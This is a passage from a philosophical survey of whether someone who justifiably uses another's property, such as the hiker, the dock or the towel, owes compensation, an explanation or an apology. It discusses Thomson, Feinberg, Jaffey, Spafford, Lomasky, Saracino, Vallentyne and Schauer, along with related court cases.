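In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, the Minnesota case that Thomson discusses, a shipowner prudently kept his ship at a dock during a storm and had to pay for the damage. Two years earlier, in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), a Vermont court had held that a dock owner acted wrongfully when he stopped a boat from mooring in an emergency. The cases suggest that a dock owner must let the ship stay but may charge its owner for the damage. It is hard to reconcile *Ploof* with the view that the dock owner keeps his full right to exclude, or *Vincent* with the view that he has no rights in the matter at all.

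*Duties and Liabilities in Private Law* (Jaffey, 2006) considers several ways to make the judgment in *Vincent* consistent. John Gardner, a legal philosopher, holds that a person can act justifiably and still commit a wrong. A man who is late for work because he stopped to help a mugging victim has wronged his employer, though he was right to stop. On this account, the shipowner was justified and also wronged the dock owner. But Gardner adds that the dock owner could have used reasonable force to remove the ship and the shipowner could have used reasonable force to stay, which he admits is "a potential problem for the law". Matthew Kramer, another legal philosopher, avoids this conflict by saying that the shipowner wronged the dock owner, who nevertheless was not free to stop him.

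Jaffey thinks that, on both of them, the law permits the shipowner to stay and also requires him to go. A settled rule ought to make clear what people should do. He says that if the Minnesota court could have acted during the storm, it would have ordered the dock owner to leave the ship alone, and would not have ordered the ship to leave. He considers Thomson's distinction no better, because it is unjust to make the shipowner pay for doing wrong if he did exactly what he should have done.

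This is not quite fair to Thomson, who says that the shipowner infringed a claim, not that he did wrong. But Jaffey could still ask why the shipowner should have to pay because he infringed a claim, and not simply because he used somebody else's dock. Jaffey also concedes that someone may in some cases act justifiably overall and yet wrongfully towards one person. He denies only that *Vincent* has to be one of those cases.

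### Liability without a broken duty

Suppose a stranger mistypes an account number and sends you £500 while you're asleep. You have done nothing wrong, and you had no duty to prevent the transfer. Jaffey would say that the stranger can recover the money simply because it was his, and that nobody needs to invent a duty not to receive it. He calls this a primary liability. The law allocates the risk of an event to one person, who must put matters right for another if it happens but has no duty to prevent it.

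Jaffey finds another example in unauthorised use. If someone borrows a machine without asking and returns it undamaged, English courts will make him pay a reasonable fee, even if the owner would neither have used it nor hired it out in the meantime. Jaffey's explanation is that whoever owns a machine also owns the value of using it, and can claim that value when someone else has had it. The fee can't be compensation for a loss, because the owner lost nothing, and it doesn't take away the profits of wrongdoing, because the borrower pays only a share of what he gained.

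Ownership therefore makes other people liable to pay for what they use, as well as giving them the more familiar duty not to use it. Jaffey thinks that an emergency can suspend the duty and leave the liability in place, because the dock "does not cease to be [the dock owner's] property" when a storm blows up. If the ship had been cruising on the lake when the wind drove it into the dock, its owner would have had to pay only if he had been careless, since he would not have been using the dock.

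This is a better explanation than Gaus's. It doesn't need the storm to turn anything into a liability, because the liability already existed. The liability wasn't invented for emergencies either, since it also accounts for the mistyped account number. A penniless hiker may go in, and she will be in debt when she comes out. The explanation also answers Feinberg, who compared the hiker to a borrower. She owes the owner something because she used what was his throughout, but it doesn't follow that she had a duty to leave it alone. If so, Thomson and Feinberg are right that the debt comes from one of the owner's rights, but wrong to conclude that the hiker infringed it.

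The account fits less well when the taker does no harm. If the hiker spends the night in an unlocked cabin without eating, burning or breaking anything, Jaffey's reasoning suggests that she owes the owner a night's rent. Thomson thought that a father who crosses a meadow on the way to hospital and does no damage need not worry about paying. Jaffey could agree, since he says it may be reasonable in an emergency to limit the owner to recovering his loss. He says this because the award in *Vincent* covered the damage to the dock, whereas the shipowner had saved a whole ship. But a sum that depends on the owner's loss looks more like compensation than a fee.

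A liability to pay also doesn't explain why Nora should have shouted before she opened Peter's gate. Her duty to ask seemed good evidence that Peter still had a claim, but *Ploof* weakens that evidence. If Peter had been at home and not entitled to refuse, Nora would not have been asking for permission in the usual sense. She might have called out because he could have brought a clean bandage, or because people like to know who is in their garden. His consent could still have mattered, since he might have told her she needn't pay. Thomson can describe that as waiving a claim against the taking itself, and Jaffey as releasing her from a liability.

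### What the courts can tell us

In *Vincent*, a court settling a real dispute thought that a man had behaved sensibly and should still pay for the damage, which is good evidence that philosophers didn't invent the combination of permission and payment. *Ploof* is evidence that an owner who turns people away in an emergency may be exceeding his rights. But courts mainly have to decide who pays, and a judge could have any of the reasons in this section for ordering the shipowner to pay. He could also think it unfair to save one's own ship by damaging someone else's dock and then leave the dock's owner to repair it. Courts also have practical aims, such as making rules easy to apply, and the resulting rules need not match anyone's moral rights.

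The Minnesota court credited theologians with the moral view that the starving man in its example may eat now and must pay later. Ernest Weinrib, in *Theology in Vincent v Lake Erie*, points out that medieval and early modern scholastics disagreed about this. They had inherited the ideas that people possessed everything in common in the Garden of Eden and that private property came after the Fall, and they had to reconcile both with the use of another person's property. If extreme need makes bread common again, the starving man has eaten bread that was as much his as the baker's, and it isn't obvious why he should pay the baker.

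American law also treats property differently from other rights. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, an article in the Notre Dame Law Review, observes that people can routinely get compensation when the law justifiably takes away their property rights. People whose speech is restricted because of a clear and present danger typically get nothing, and neither do those who lose equal protection to a "compelling" governmental interest. If compensation is owed whenever someone justifiably infringes a right, then either no one infringed these people's rights or the courts have failed to award them what they were owed. The article raises the possibility that the law ought to compensate them too. Jaffey's account suggests a less drastic explanation. The shipowner got the use of a dock, which has a price, but a government that silences a speaker does not get the use of his speech.

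## The view that infringing a right creates no special duty to pay

Phillip Montague thought that Feinberg's hiker owes the cabin's owner nothing. In a 1984 article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, he argued that only wrongful acts create duties to compensate. The following year the journal published replies by Nancy Davis and Peter Westen, along with Montague's answer to both. The dispute concerns three statements that cannot all be true:

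1. The hiker acts permissibly.
2. She owes the owner compensation.
3. Only wrongful acts create duties to compensate.

Montague accepts the third, so he thinks that if the first is true, the second is false. Thomson and Feinberg accept the first two and must reject the third, as must anyone who holds the compensation thesis and thinks that rights can be infringed permissibly. Spafford counts Davis (1985), in *Rights, permission, and compensation*, as a supporter of that thesis, and cites her for the worry that it would be unfair to leave right-holders with costs that somebody else created by infringing their rights. Westen also criticised Montague's argument, but doing so does not require accepting the compensation thesis, and Spafford does not list him among its supporters.

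Montague supported his view by comparing the hiker with a vandal. A vandal who smashes another person's property owes compensation, and Montague found it "extremely implausible" that a man who permissibly burns furniture should owe it as well. Loren Lomasky quotes the passage in his reply, a chapter of *Compensatory Justice*, edited by Chapman (1991).

This view is more plausible than it sounds, since a thief and Feinberg's innocent borrower both have to return what they took. The vandal may also deserve punishment, but the hiker does not. Lomasky accepts the point about punishment but thinks the real difficulty is explaining why a guiltless person should bear any burden.

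Once the chairs have burnt, however, an innocent person has to bear the loss. If the hiker doesn't pay, the loss stays with the owner, who is as innocent as she is. Lomasky considered and rejected the suggestion that they should therefore each bear half. Spafford thinks something like this suggestion is right.

### The email and the twin

Spafford argues against the compensation thesis, which he takes to imply that only the infringer acquires such a duty to pay. His main examples concern people who have been misled.

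In one case, adapted from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, an unforeseeable glitch makes a man's computer email a woman, giving her permission to do something and asking her to do it. She does it, and he suffers a great loss. Spafford doesn't specify the act, so suppose the email comes from Peter's account and asks Nora to cut down his apple tree, which she does. She could have rung him to check, but most people wouldn't, and Spafford doesn't think she was negligent.

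The other example is adapted from Jeff McMahan. A woman does not know that her identical twin, a well-known mass murderer, is on a killing spree. The woman's car breaks down and she walks up to a stranger to ask for help. The stranger, who has seen the twin's picture on the news, knocks her unconscious before she can say anything.

In both cases, the agent goes against a claim the victim really has, though nobody could blame her for it. Spafford says she wrongs the victim, and he also thinks her act is impermissible all things considered. In Thomson's terms, both acts are violations with a good excuse.

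Spafford then argues that a theory of rights cannot include all of the following:

1. The agent wrongs the victim in these cases.
2. Whoever infringes a claim acquires a special duty to compensate the victim.
3. It is unfair to make a blameless agent bear the whole cost of what she did, and this unfairness is enough to rule out a theory that requires it.

He calls this a trilemma because a theorist has to give up one of the three. He gives up the second, the compensation thesis.

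### Trying to keep the thesis

A defender of the thesis might say that Nora never went against a claim of Peter's because he had lost it. Spafford asks how. People usually lose claims by consenting or by forfeiting them through their actions. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, but Peter did nothing and his state of mind didn't change. The woman with the broken-down car didn't consent either, and she didn't forfeit a claim by having a murderous sister.

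Specified rights, which have built-in exceptions, are attractive in the hiker's case because they explain why she may break in. But Spafford thinks the acts in his examples are impermissible, and the act in Peter's case would be permissible if Peter's claim had an exception for convincing emails or if he involuntarily lost the claim when the email arrived.

This part of the argument relies on the contestable judgement that Nora acts impermissibly. Some philosophers would say that she acts permissibly when she does what all her evidence indicates the owner wants. They may still think that Peter keeps his claim, but they can't reject the exception because it implies that her act is permissible.

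Renée Jorgensen, whose 2019 article on consent discusses such blameless mistakes, rejects the third statement. She concedes that there is something troubling about making a conscientious person pay. But somebody will bear the cost, and she thinks leaving it with the victim would be even more unfair. One might add in her support that Nora at least caused the stump in Peter's garden.

Jorgensen also worries about people who are especially likely to have their rights infringed by mistake. Suppose that a social practice regularly misleads others about what a certain woman wants. Without compensation, she would bear the losses from all of their mistakes, whereas if those who infringed her rights had to compensate her, each would be responsible only for his own mistake.

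Spafford replies that Nora and Peter should each bear half the cost, because if nobody is to blame, it is arbitrary to put all of it on either of them. If two people mistakenly infringe the same woman's claims on separate occasions, each of the three should bear a third of the cost of each mistake, so that she does not bear more than the others.

The answer about the unlucky woman works only because the person who made the second mistake helps to pay for the first, even though he had nothing to do with it. If she split each bill with whoever had caused it, she would pay half of every bill, and Jorgensen's worry would come back. Spafford's proposal therefore reduces the agent's share to the same amount as a bystander's.

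Jorgensen offers other reasons for making the agent pay. One is that the victim hasn't consented to the act, and she would properly bear the cost if she had. Spafford points out that there might be other good reasons for leaving a cost with somebody. Jorgensen also thinks that paying can educate people who rely on bad conventions, such as taking a woman's "no" to mean "yes". That is partly an empirical question, but Spafford suspects that having to apologise would teach them at least as much, since an adequate apology, unlike a payment, requires understanding what one did wrong.

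Even if sharing is fairer, the trilemma has a gap. The thesis is that the agent must pay *at least part* of the cost, and the third statement is only that it would be unfair for her to bear *all* of it. Nora could owe Peter half the value of his tree without contradicting either. To reject this weaker version, Spafford needs to show that she owes her half for the same reason anyone else would owe a share. The trilemma doesn't show that by itself, but his other argument, from equality, is meant to.

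### The argument from equality

Luck egalitarians hold that an inequality is unjust unless it reflects a choice for which the worse-off person may be held responsible. Spafford calls such choices "sanctionable", though they need not be wrong. A person who gambles and loses may have no complaint about being poorer than her neighbour, but a person born with a painful illness has a complaint about being worse off.

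To work out which choices count, Spafford compares three people who have each been bitten by a coyote and left in pain that nobody can treat. One was a baby on the front step. Another wrestled the coyote for fun. The third went for a run in a safe part of a city and met a coyote that had just escaped from the zoo. Spafford thinks it would be unfair for the baby or the runner to end up worse off than everyone else, but not for the wrestler. If an unlucky person loses *x* and there are *n* people who are otherwise equally well off, justice requires each of them to bear *x/n*.

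To explain the difference, Spafford starts from an account in *When bad things happen to good people* (Thaysen and Albertsen 2016). The usual version of luck egalitarianism implies that people who make themselves worse off by preventing harm to others are not eligible for compensation, since they chose to help. Thaysen and Albertsen find this counterintuitive. On the account Spafford takes from them, a choice counts against a person when it creates a cost that somebody must bear, which means that another choice open to her would have left more advantage in total. ("Advantage" stands for whatever a theory of justice ought to distribute.) This applies to the wrestler, but it also applies to the runner, who would not have been bitten if she had stayed at home. So Spafford adds that a person must be to blame for the cost, which she can't be if she had no way of foreseeing it.

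The compensation thesis singles Nora out to pay for the tree although she is not to blame. Under this version of luck egalitarianism, nobody may be singled out in that way. Spafford therefore concludes that anyone who accepts the thesis must reject a plausible version of a popular theory of justice.

He also works out what happens when a blameless infringement does some good. Suppose there are only two people, equally well off, and one does something that gains her 100 units of advantage but makes the other lose 20. The total gain is 80. Equality requires that each end up 40 ahead, so the agent must hand over 60, of which 20 makes up for the victim's loss and 40 is the victim's share of the total gain. In general, if the agent gains *y* and the victim loses *x*, each should end up (*y* − *x*)/2 ahead.

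If the compensation thesis required a further payment of 20, the agent would end up 20 ahead and the victim 60 ahead, though neither would have done anything to justify the difference. Since the victim has already recovered his whole loss, Spafford sees no reason in fairness to pay him again. The victim already receives three times what he lost because equality requires it, and he would have been entitled to an equal share of the gain even if the agent had infringed no claim of his.

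Many people will not find this argument compelling. Spafford himself says it might not trouble libertarians, who reject luck egalitarianism. He also needs a version of luck egalitarianism that gives individuals rights against one another, but some egalitarians think only that inequality makes the world worse, and they can weigh that against other things. His own version, which he has defended at greater length elsewhere, replaces property claims with egalitarian claims over resources. The argument against the compensation thesis doesn't officially depend on this version, but the version matters to anyone using the argument to settle a dispute about a cabin, because under it the owner lacks the kind of right over the cabin that Thomson and Feinberg assumed.

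One objection from legal theory is that compensation belongs to corrective justice, which puts right what one person has done to another, while luck egalitarianism belongs to distributive justice, which is about people's overall shares. Spafford grants the distinction but thinks the two still conflict, because both tell people how much to transfer. He says that if a trespasser owes $1,000 rather than $5, this is because of what each party ought to end up with.

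Another way to reconcile the two principles is to distinguish a duty to pay somebody from a duty to bear the final cost. An insured driver who knocks down a wall owes its owner money, but her insurer bears most of the cost. Similarly, Nora might owe Peter the full price of the tree and then be entitled to help from everybody else, since she was unlucky to receive that email. Peter would have a special claim against her, and she would end up no worse off than other people. This possibility is easy to miss in Spafford's examples because they contain only two people. If only Peter could help Nora with the bill, asking him to help would be the same as letting her pay him less.

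### Whose projects?

Lomasky thinks that asking who was innocent is the wrong way to decide who pays. He describes people as "project pursuers", each with ends of their own that give them reasons other people don't share. The hiker has an overwhelming reason to break into the cabin, because otherwise she will die and her projects will end. The owner can see that it would be unreasonable to demand that she stay outside. But afterwards he can say that her reasons were not his, and that he shouldn't have to pay for saving her projects when his own were set back.

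The hiker and the owner are both innocent, so her innocence doesn't settle who should pay. Lomasky decides the question with the principle that when either a person herself or others could supply something she needs, the responsibility falls first on her. The hiker has every reason to pay for some furniture to save her life, while the owner, though he may be glad that she survived, has no comparable reason to pay.

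This also explains why Lomasky rejected the equal split. It seems fair to a detached observer who cares only about how innocent everyone is, but neither the hiker nor the owner has any reason to take that point of view. He adds in a note that if innocence is what matters, it is hard to see why only these two should share the loss, since many other people are just as innocent. A luck egalitarian can accept that the loss should be shared more widely, and Spafford's formula *x/n* already includes this result. If eight billion people were equally fortunate, the hiker's share of the cost of a broken window would be too small to pay.

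Spafford has two replies to Lomasky. The first is that the person who infringes a claim is often not the one who benefits. Montague had made a similar argument in his answer to Davis and Westen. In the original case, Nora took the towel for a cyclist she had never met, so by Lomasky's reasoning the cyclist should pay Peter. In Thomson's case of the locked box, the child or his family should presumably pay, although Thomson says that the rescuers must.

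Lomasky uses "projects" to mean the enduring commitments that give a life its shape. Stopping once to help a stranger is hardly such a commitment, so it would be hard for him to argue that saving the cyclist became Nora's project when she opened the gate. The reply therefore shows that his argument can't support the compensation thesis in general, but doesn't apply to the hiker, who broke in to save herself.

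Spafford's second reply is that if luck egalitarianism is true, the agent doesn't really keep the benefit. In the example above, she produced 100 and had to give away 60. Her act advanced what Spafford calls "a collective egalitarian project", and she chose only the project's particular shape. If she refuses to share, she does owe the victim money, but on grounds of equality.

This reply has force only for someone who already accepts luck egalitarianism. It also fits the hiker's case badly, because the main benefit of her act is that she is alive, and she can't give the owner 60 per cent of that. She and the owner also didn't start out equal in the relevant sense, since she was about to freeze and he was not. Breaking in brought her back to roughly the position he was already in. If their lives were otherwise equally good and the damage comes to 20, a luck egalitarian who considers only these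 two people should say that she owes him 10.

### Does the old reason still apply?

Gardner argues more directly for a duty to pay. Every duty has a reason behind it, and that reason remains when someone fails to do what the duty required. Someone who forgets to pay her bus fare can no longer pay before the ride, but she can still post a cheque. This would serve part of the reason for paying, which was that the company should receive money for its service. Spafford calls the argument elegant but raises two objections to it.

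Gardner's argument faces two objections. First, payment may not serve the reason behind every duty. If it doesn't, the argument fails to support the compensation thesis in its general form. Second, the reason may apply equally to somebody else. If what matters is that the company gets its money, another passenger's cheque would do just as well, so Gardner hasn't explained why the forgetful passenger in particular should pay. To say that she has a special reason because she broke her duty would repeat the compensation thesis.

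The second objection depends on how we describe everyone's reason for leaving Peter's towel alone. If the reason is that Peter should have a towel, his neighbour has as much reason to replace it as Nora has. If each person's reason is not to deprive Peter of his things, the neighbour has already fully complied with it, and only Nora has something left to put right. Directed duties seem closer to the second description, since each person owes Peter her own restraint. Gardner would still have to explain why giving Peter money counts as a way of not depriving him.

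Spafford argues that infringing a claim still makes a difference even if it creates no special duty to pay, because an agent who blamelessly wrongs someone owes an apology and the unlucky runner doesn't. This works for the email and the twin, but less well for the hiker, who did nothing wrong and so has nothing to apologise for.

### What survives for the hiker

The people in Spafford's two main examples are mistaken about something important. Nora, for instance, thinks that Peter wants the tree cut down. The hiker knows that the cabin isn't hers and that burning the chairs will destroy them, and she burns them to avoid freezing. She benefits from the owner's loss, whereas Nora gains nothing from cutting down the tree. It is therefore much harder to believe that asking the hiker to pay would be unfair.

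The trilemma is also easier to escape in the hiker's case. Spafford refused to say that the victims in his examples had lost their claims, because this would make the acts permissible. The hiker's act *is* permissible, so a defender of specified rights can say that the owner has no claim against it. Thomson and Feinberg won't want to say that, but Spafford's reason for rejecting it doesn't apply here.

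On Spafford's reading, Thomson and Frederick avoid his attack by excusing blameless people from paying. He complains that they give no principled reason for this exception, and offers his own argument to supply one. Accepting it would be awkward for them, since it would also cancel the hiker's debt.

A narrower exception would leave more of the duty to pay intact. *Responsibility and Compensation Rights*, a book chapter, considers whether people whose rights have been intruded upon are entitled to full compensation or only to compensation for harm for which the intruder was responsible, for example because it was a foreseeable result of her free choices. If compensation were limited in this way, Nora might not have to pay for the tree, but the hiker would still have to pay for the chairs, whose loss she could hardly have failed to foresee.

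The argument from equality applies more easily to the hiker. By Thaysen and Albertsen's test, she made no choice that counts against her, since her only alternative was to die, a far greater loss than some furniture. A luck egalitarian should therefore object if she alone ends up worse off because of the blizzard. But the same reasoning makes her debt depend on how well her life and the owner's have otherwise gone. If the owner was already better off than she was, through luck alone, and by more than the value of the furniture, she would owe him nothing and he might owe her something. Feinberg expected readers to agree that she should pay for the furniture without first asking how well off either of them was, and most probably did. A person who accepts luck egalitarianism as a guide to taxation can reasonably doubt that it should also determine what the hiker owes.

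So Spafford gives a good reason to doubt that infringing a claim always creates a special duty to pay. A computer glitch may cause someone to infringe a claim, and it is far from obvious that she alone should bear any of the cost. But a more modest thesis survives, that a person who knowingly takes or uses what belongs to someone else for her own purposes owes the owner at least part of what this costs him. This thesis covers the hiker but leaves open whether Nora or the cyclist should pay for the towel.

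The modest thesis gives Thomson and Feinberg less than they wanted, because a critic can say that the hiker owes money for knowingly benefiting at the owner's expense, and that his right is irrelevant. But that can't be the whole explanation. In one of Lomasky's examples, a man invents a better doughnut recipe and drives a rival shop out of business. He too may have known that he would gain at another person's expense, but he owes the rival nothing, because the rival had no right to keep his customers. The hiker owes the owner something partly because the chairs were his. Jaffey would agree with this, but he denies that the hiker had a duty to leave the chairs alone.

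## What is owed after a justified taking, by whom and how much

When Nora gets home, she could put money through Peter's letterbox or buy him a new towel. She could also write a note explaining about the cyclist, and in it thank Peter, say she regrets spoiling the towel, or apologise for taking it. Philosophers who agree that she owes Peter something often have different items from this list in mind.

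Thomson says that the rescuers who break open the locked box must at least offer to pay. Feinberg says that the hiker owes compensation, and mentions gratitude and regret only as fitting. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher whose *The Right and the Good* (1930) lies behind much of this debate, thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise in order to relieve another person's distress will feel "compunction", which he distinguished from shame and repentance, and has a duty to make it up to the promisee somehow. Nozick wrote in 1968 that if you miss a dinner because you stopped to help an accident victim, you must call your hostess as soon as you can and explain why. Da Silva discusses Ross and Nozick in *The Traces Left Behind*, an article on when a right act leaves such duties, and counts even an explanation as a form of compensation.

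Explanation and payment are best treated separately, because Nora can owe one without the other. If she has no money, or the towel comes out of the wash as good as new, she has little or nothing to pay, but she should still tell Peter what happened. He comes home to an open gate and an empty washing line, and for all he knows someone has robbed him. After reading her note, he can judge whether there was an emergency and whether she needed his towel.

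Regret is harder to treat as a duty, since people can't feel things at will. Da Silva points out that Ross's own views about this may have prevented him from recognising a duty to feel compunction. However, Nora can decide whether to express regret and whether to apologise.

### Apologising for what was not wrong

Frederick Schauer, in *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights*, suggests that someone who wrongly deprives another of a right may owe an apology, while someone who is right to do so owes at least an explanation. That distinction seems sensible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology* defines an apology more broadly, as declaring regret, remorse or sorrow for having "insulted, failed, injured, harmed or wronged another". By that definition Nora could apologise for the harm alone, but it doesn't follow that she has to.

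Cohen (2024), in *Rights and Duties of Apology*, holds that people can have rights and duties regarding apology as a matter of justice. The duties he discusses arise from a transgression. In one example, a wrongdoer writes about his remorse in a journal but never approaches the victim, who happens to find and read it. Each later learns that the other knows. Cohen thinks this does much of what an ordinary apology does, because it reaffirms that the victim deserved better.

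Cohen also says that a meaningful apology should express some moral transformation in the person apologizing. Nora has not changed in this way and would take the towel again, so his account gives no reason to think she owes Peter an apology. But Cohen also values apologies because they offer the other person an account of what happened, which they can accept or reject, and Nora can give Peter such an account without confessing to wrongdoing.

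*Sorry for Being Right* (Saracino 2024) argues that people can have a duty to apologise for acts that were not wrong. In the paper's example, you rightly divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills a young railway worker. His mother comes to your door in tears and asks why you chose to kill her son. You could hardly tell her that you made the correct choice and so have nothing to apologise for.

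Saracino argues that someone who harms an innocent person has a duty to relieve the harm if the burden on her is reasonable, even if she was right to cause it, and that an apology is a suitable way to relieve it. He doesn't claim to prove that this duty exists, but relies on the fact that almost everyone accepts it. He applies the argument to Churchill's decision to bomb German cities in late 1940. Assuming for the sake of argument that the decision was right, he thinks Churchill or a later prime minister should have apologised to the families of the innocent dead.

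Saracino thinks you should apologise to the mother. A critic might say that you should only tell her how sorry you are for her loss and explain why you did it. Saracino replies that by justifying yourself you would only insist again that you were right, which is no comfort to her, whereas by apologising you would recognise the value of her son's life. You can apologise in his sense without accepting blame or wishing you had chosen differently. He even thinks the apology is more credible if you admit that you would do the same again.

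Without those elements, an apology consists of a frank account of what you did, regret that it was necessary, and recognition that the son mattered and had rights. The critic could tell the mother all of this too. Saracino is right that the mother shouldn't have to listen to a lecture on your good judgement, but the rest of the disagreement is largely about whether to call this an apology.

His reason for requiring an apology is also doubtful. If the point is to comfort the mother, an insincere apology would work as well if she believed it, and Saracino accepts in a footnote that the appearance of honesty might be enough. Peter may also need no comforting, since he may have six other towels and be delighted to hear about the cyclist, but Nora still shouldn't keep quiet.

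The argument may also require too many apologies. Saracino counts any setback to a person's interests as harm, but he says that someone who beats you to a job owes you no apology, because you accepted the risk of losing when you applied. Suppose, though, that a man has hoped to marry a friend, without ever telling her, and she marries somebody else. It is a stretch to say that he had entered a competition, yet she has nothing to apologise for. The obvious difference between him and the railway worker is that the worker had a claim not to be killed, while the man had no claim that his friend not marry. Saracino comes close to this explanation when he says that an apology affirms the worker's rights. But he also says that the emergency may have temporarily suspended those rights, in which case you infringed none of them.

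Nora can therefore tell Peter she is sorry about the towel, as long as she doesn't imply that she should have left it on the line. She owes him an acknowledgement that the towel was his and that she took it without his consent.

### Eighty or a hundred

Suppose the rescuers in Thomson's example break your box and use up your drug, which costs you 100. If they owe you compensation in the ordinary sense, as Feinberg's comparison with repaying a debt suggests, they owe you 100. At the end of her 1977 article, Thomson says they needn't pay you the whole cost. If there are four rescuers, the cost should be split equally among the five of you, so they pay you 80 and you bear the other 20.

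Thomson reports that kind-hearted students sometimes doubt whether the rescuers should have to pay anything, since they acted to save a child's life. She answers that the burden of meeting the child's need should be shared fairly, so the rescuers may not leave you with the entire cost, but you have no right to escape your part of it.

Thomson argues for sharing the burden by imagining a state with eleven citizens, one of whom will die without a certain drug. Eight of the others want to help and could together provide enough of it, but they would have barely enough left for themselves. The remaining two have plenty and refuse to give any. Thomson thinks it would be indecent for a community not to meet a need like this if it could do so with little sacrifice. She concludes that the citizens have to meet it and that, as with any other project they have to carry out, it is only fair that they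 share the burden.

This is also why she avoids the word "compensation". The article cites her lecture from a year earlier, where she had used the word, for the view that the rescuers must compensate you because compensation is repayment for a wrong. She now thinks this is a bad way to put it, because the rescuers' payment is meant less to make up for your loss than to reduce it until it is no greater than theirs.

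In general, if the loss is *L* and there are *n* rescuers, they owe the owner *nL*/(*n* + 1) between them. A lone rescuer like Nora would pay half the price of the towel, while a crowd of ninety-nine would together pay 99 per cent of it. It would be strange for an ordinary debt to depend on how many people turned up, but you would expect that of a whip-round.

The sum also assumes that the rescuers have no other expenses. If they hired a car or paid a nurse, those costs are also part of the burden of saving the child. Thomson doesn't calculate the shares, but if each of the five should end up bearing the same amount, the results are as follows.

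| Rescuers' own expenses | Total burden | Each person's share | What the rescuers owe you |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| 400 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 200 | nothing: you owe them 100 |

The last line is hard to believe, because it means you would come home to a broken box and a bill from the people who broke it. Thomson could avoid this result by counting only your loss, but then she would have to explain why the cost of your drug should be shared and the cost of the nurse shouldn't.

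Suppose instead that one of five rescuers owns the drug and fetches it from her own cupboard. If it cost her 100, Thomson's reasoning implies that the other four should each pay her 20, although nobody has infringed her rights. Under the rule, she therefore receives the same amount as the owner of the locked box, so the payment to him is poor evidence that the rescuers infringed one of his rights.

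Fair shares also don't have to be equal. One arrangement Thomson considers for the state of eleven is a proportional tax, under which the two people with ample supplies provide most of the drug and the others a grain or two each. By the same reasoning, if you are rich and the rescuers are poor, perhaps you should bear more than 20.

### Sharing in a blizzard

The hiker in the cabin takes what she needs to save herself, and there is no child or group of rescuers. If she and the owner had to share the cost of keeping her alive, he would have to pay for half of his own furniture. Thomson's reason for sharing was that the citizens had to meet the need together. A sick child cannot pay for his own medicine, but the hiker can pay for the chairs once she is safe, and if she does, no cost is left to share. Lomasky's argument about projects leads to the same conclusion.

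But suppose the owner had been at home, let her in, given her soup and put extra logs on the fire. It would be mean of him to bill her for the soup. He would have met part of her need at little cost to himself, as we expect people to do in a blizzard, and it isn't obvious that being away should entitle him to the price of the soup. The cases do differ, because in Feinberg's she helped herself and he had no chance to be generous, so she has good reason to offer to pay and he has good reason to refuse.

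If her host had burnt his dining chairs to keep her warm, she should certainly offer to replace them, unlike the soup. So it seems reasonable to expect an owner to absorb the small costs of saving a stranger's life, and the stranger to pay the large ones when she can. Thomson's rule, applied to the cabin, would instead have each of them pay half the cost of both the soup and the chairs.

### The taker, the person saved, and everyone else

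In *Responsibility and Compensation Rights*, Peter Vallentyne considers a limit that spares a taker from paying for harm she could not reasonably have foreseen. The limit applies only if her intrusion was not wrong or she could not reasonably have known that it was. Someone who knowingly violates a right must pay for all the harm that results. Suppose the cabin's owner had sewn £5,000 into an armchair cushion. A burglar who burns the chair for fun owes him for the chair and the banknotes, but the hiker owes him only for the chair.

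This view is more attractive than making an innocent taker compensate the owner for every unexpected loss. It doesn't reduce Nora's debt, since anyone can foresee what will happen to a towel pressed against a bleeding thigh. It also doesn't matter on this view that Nora gained nothing, because Vallentyne is concerned with what owners can claim from the people who intrude on their rights, and the cyclist did not intrude on Peter's.

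Still, the cyclist got the benefit, and if she is well enough to pay, it would be ungracious of her to leave Nora to pay. People usually can't charge you for services you didn't order, but the cyclist would have asked for the towel if she had been thinking clearly, and she can hardly say she would rather have gone without it. The simplest arrangement is for Peter to seek payment from Nora, who took his property, and for Nora to seek it from the cyclist.

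The cyclist cannot take over the duty to explain in the same way. Da Silva imagines a hiker who is in no danger herself but finds someone starving and breaks into the cabin to feed him. An early reader of the article thought she owed the owner neither compensation nor an apology, but agreed that she should explain. The starving man could send the owner a cheque, but he may not know why she chose that cabin or what else she tried.

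There is also a case for spreading the cost among everyone. If passers-by have to pay for what they use to save a stranger, some of them will not help. And if Thomson is right that a community has to meet needs of this kind, it seems arbitrary to charge only those who happened to be nearby. Spafford would divide a blameless person's costs among all who are equally well off, for reasons of equality. This would be far too complicated for a towel, but governments regularly collect money from millions of people to compensate individuals for their losses.

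### When the state takes

When a government takes somebody's land to build a hospital, it acts on behalf of the people who will benefit, and they pay through their taxes. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution requires "just compensation" for such takings, even when they are justified. Schauer gives examples of people who go uncompensated when the state justifiably overrides other kinds of rights.

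When a speaker has done nothing wrong but her audience threatens mass violence, American law requires the police to act against the crowd first. If that fails, the danger is real, and stopping her is the only way to prevent the violence, they may silence her, and she gets nothing in return. Barbara Grutter, who would probably have got into the University of Michigan's law school but for its affirmative action policy, also received nothing when the Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2003. Schauer takes the Court to have accepted that a compelling public interest overrode her right to equal protection.

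If the law started to compensate people like these, the redress needn't be money. Schauer imagines a celebrity who promises to come to your party but has to go to his sick mother instead, and suggests that the celebrity might offer to pay for another party and attend it. Similarly, a city that silences a speaker could later give her a hall and a police guard.

Schauer instead revises our view of what the right was. A defendant in a criminal trial has a right that the state prove its case beyond reasonable doubt before it locks him up, not a right to go free. Perhaps the right to free speech is likewise a right that the state not silence people without a much better reason than it needs for its other restrictions. If the state has such a reason when it silences a speaker, she has received everything her right entitled her to, and the state owes her nothing more.

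This fits much of American law, but not the payments for land. It also can't explain why Nora would owe Peter anything for his towel. If Peter's right is only that nobody take his towel without a very good reason, then Nora had such a reason and owes him nothing. Schauer doesn't choose between the two responses, and admits that each leaves part of the law looking anomalous.

### Why a claim that lost should still matter

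If the cyclist's need outweighed Peter's claim, it is puzzling that the claim still matters the next morning. A common explanation is that the duty, the right, or the reason behind them survives the taking.

Schauer gives the first explanation when he says that an obligation persists even when a weightier one overrides it. This explanation works well for duties that people can perform late. If you miss lunch with a friend because of a family emergency, you can have lunch with her next week, and Schauer suggests you might also pick up the bill. But Nora's duty was to leave the towel alone, which she can't do late.

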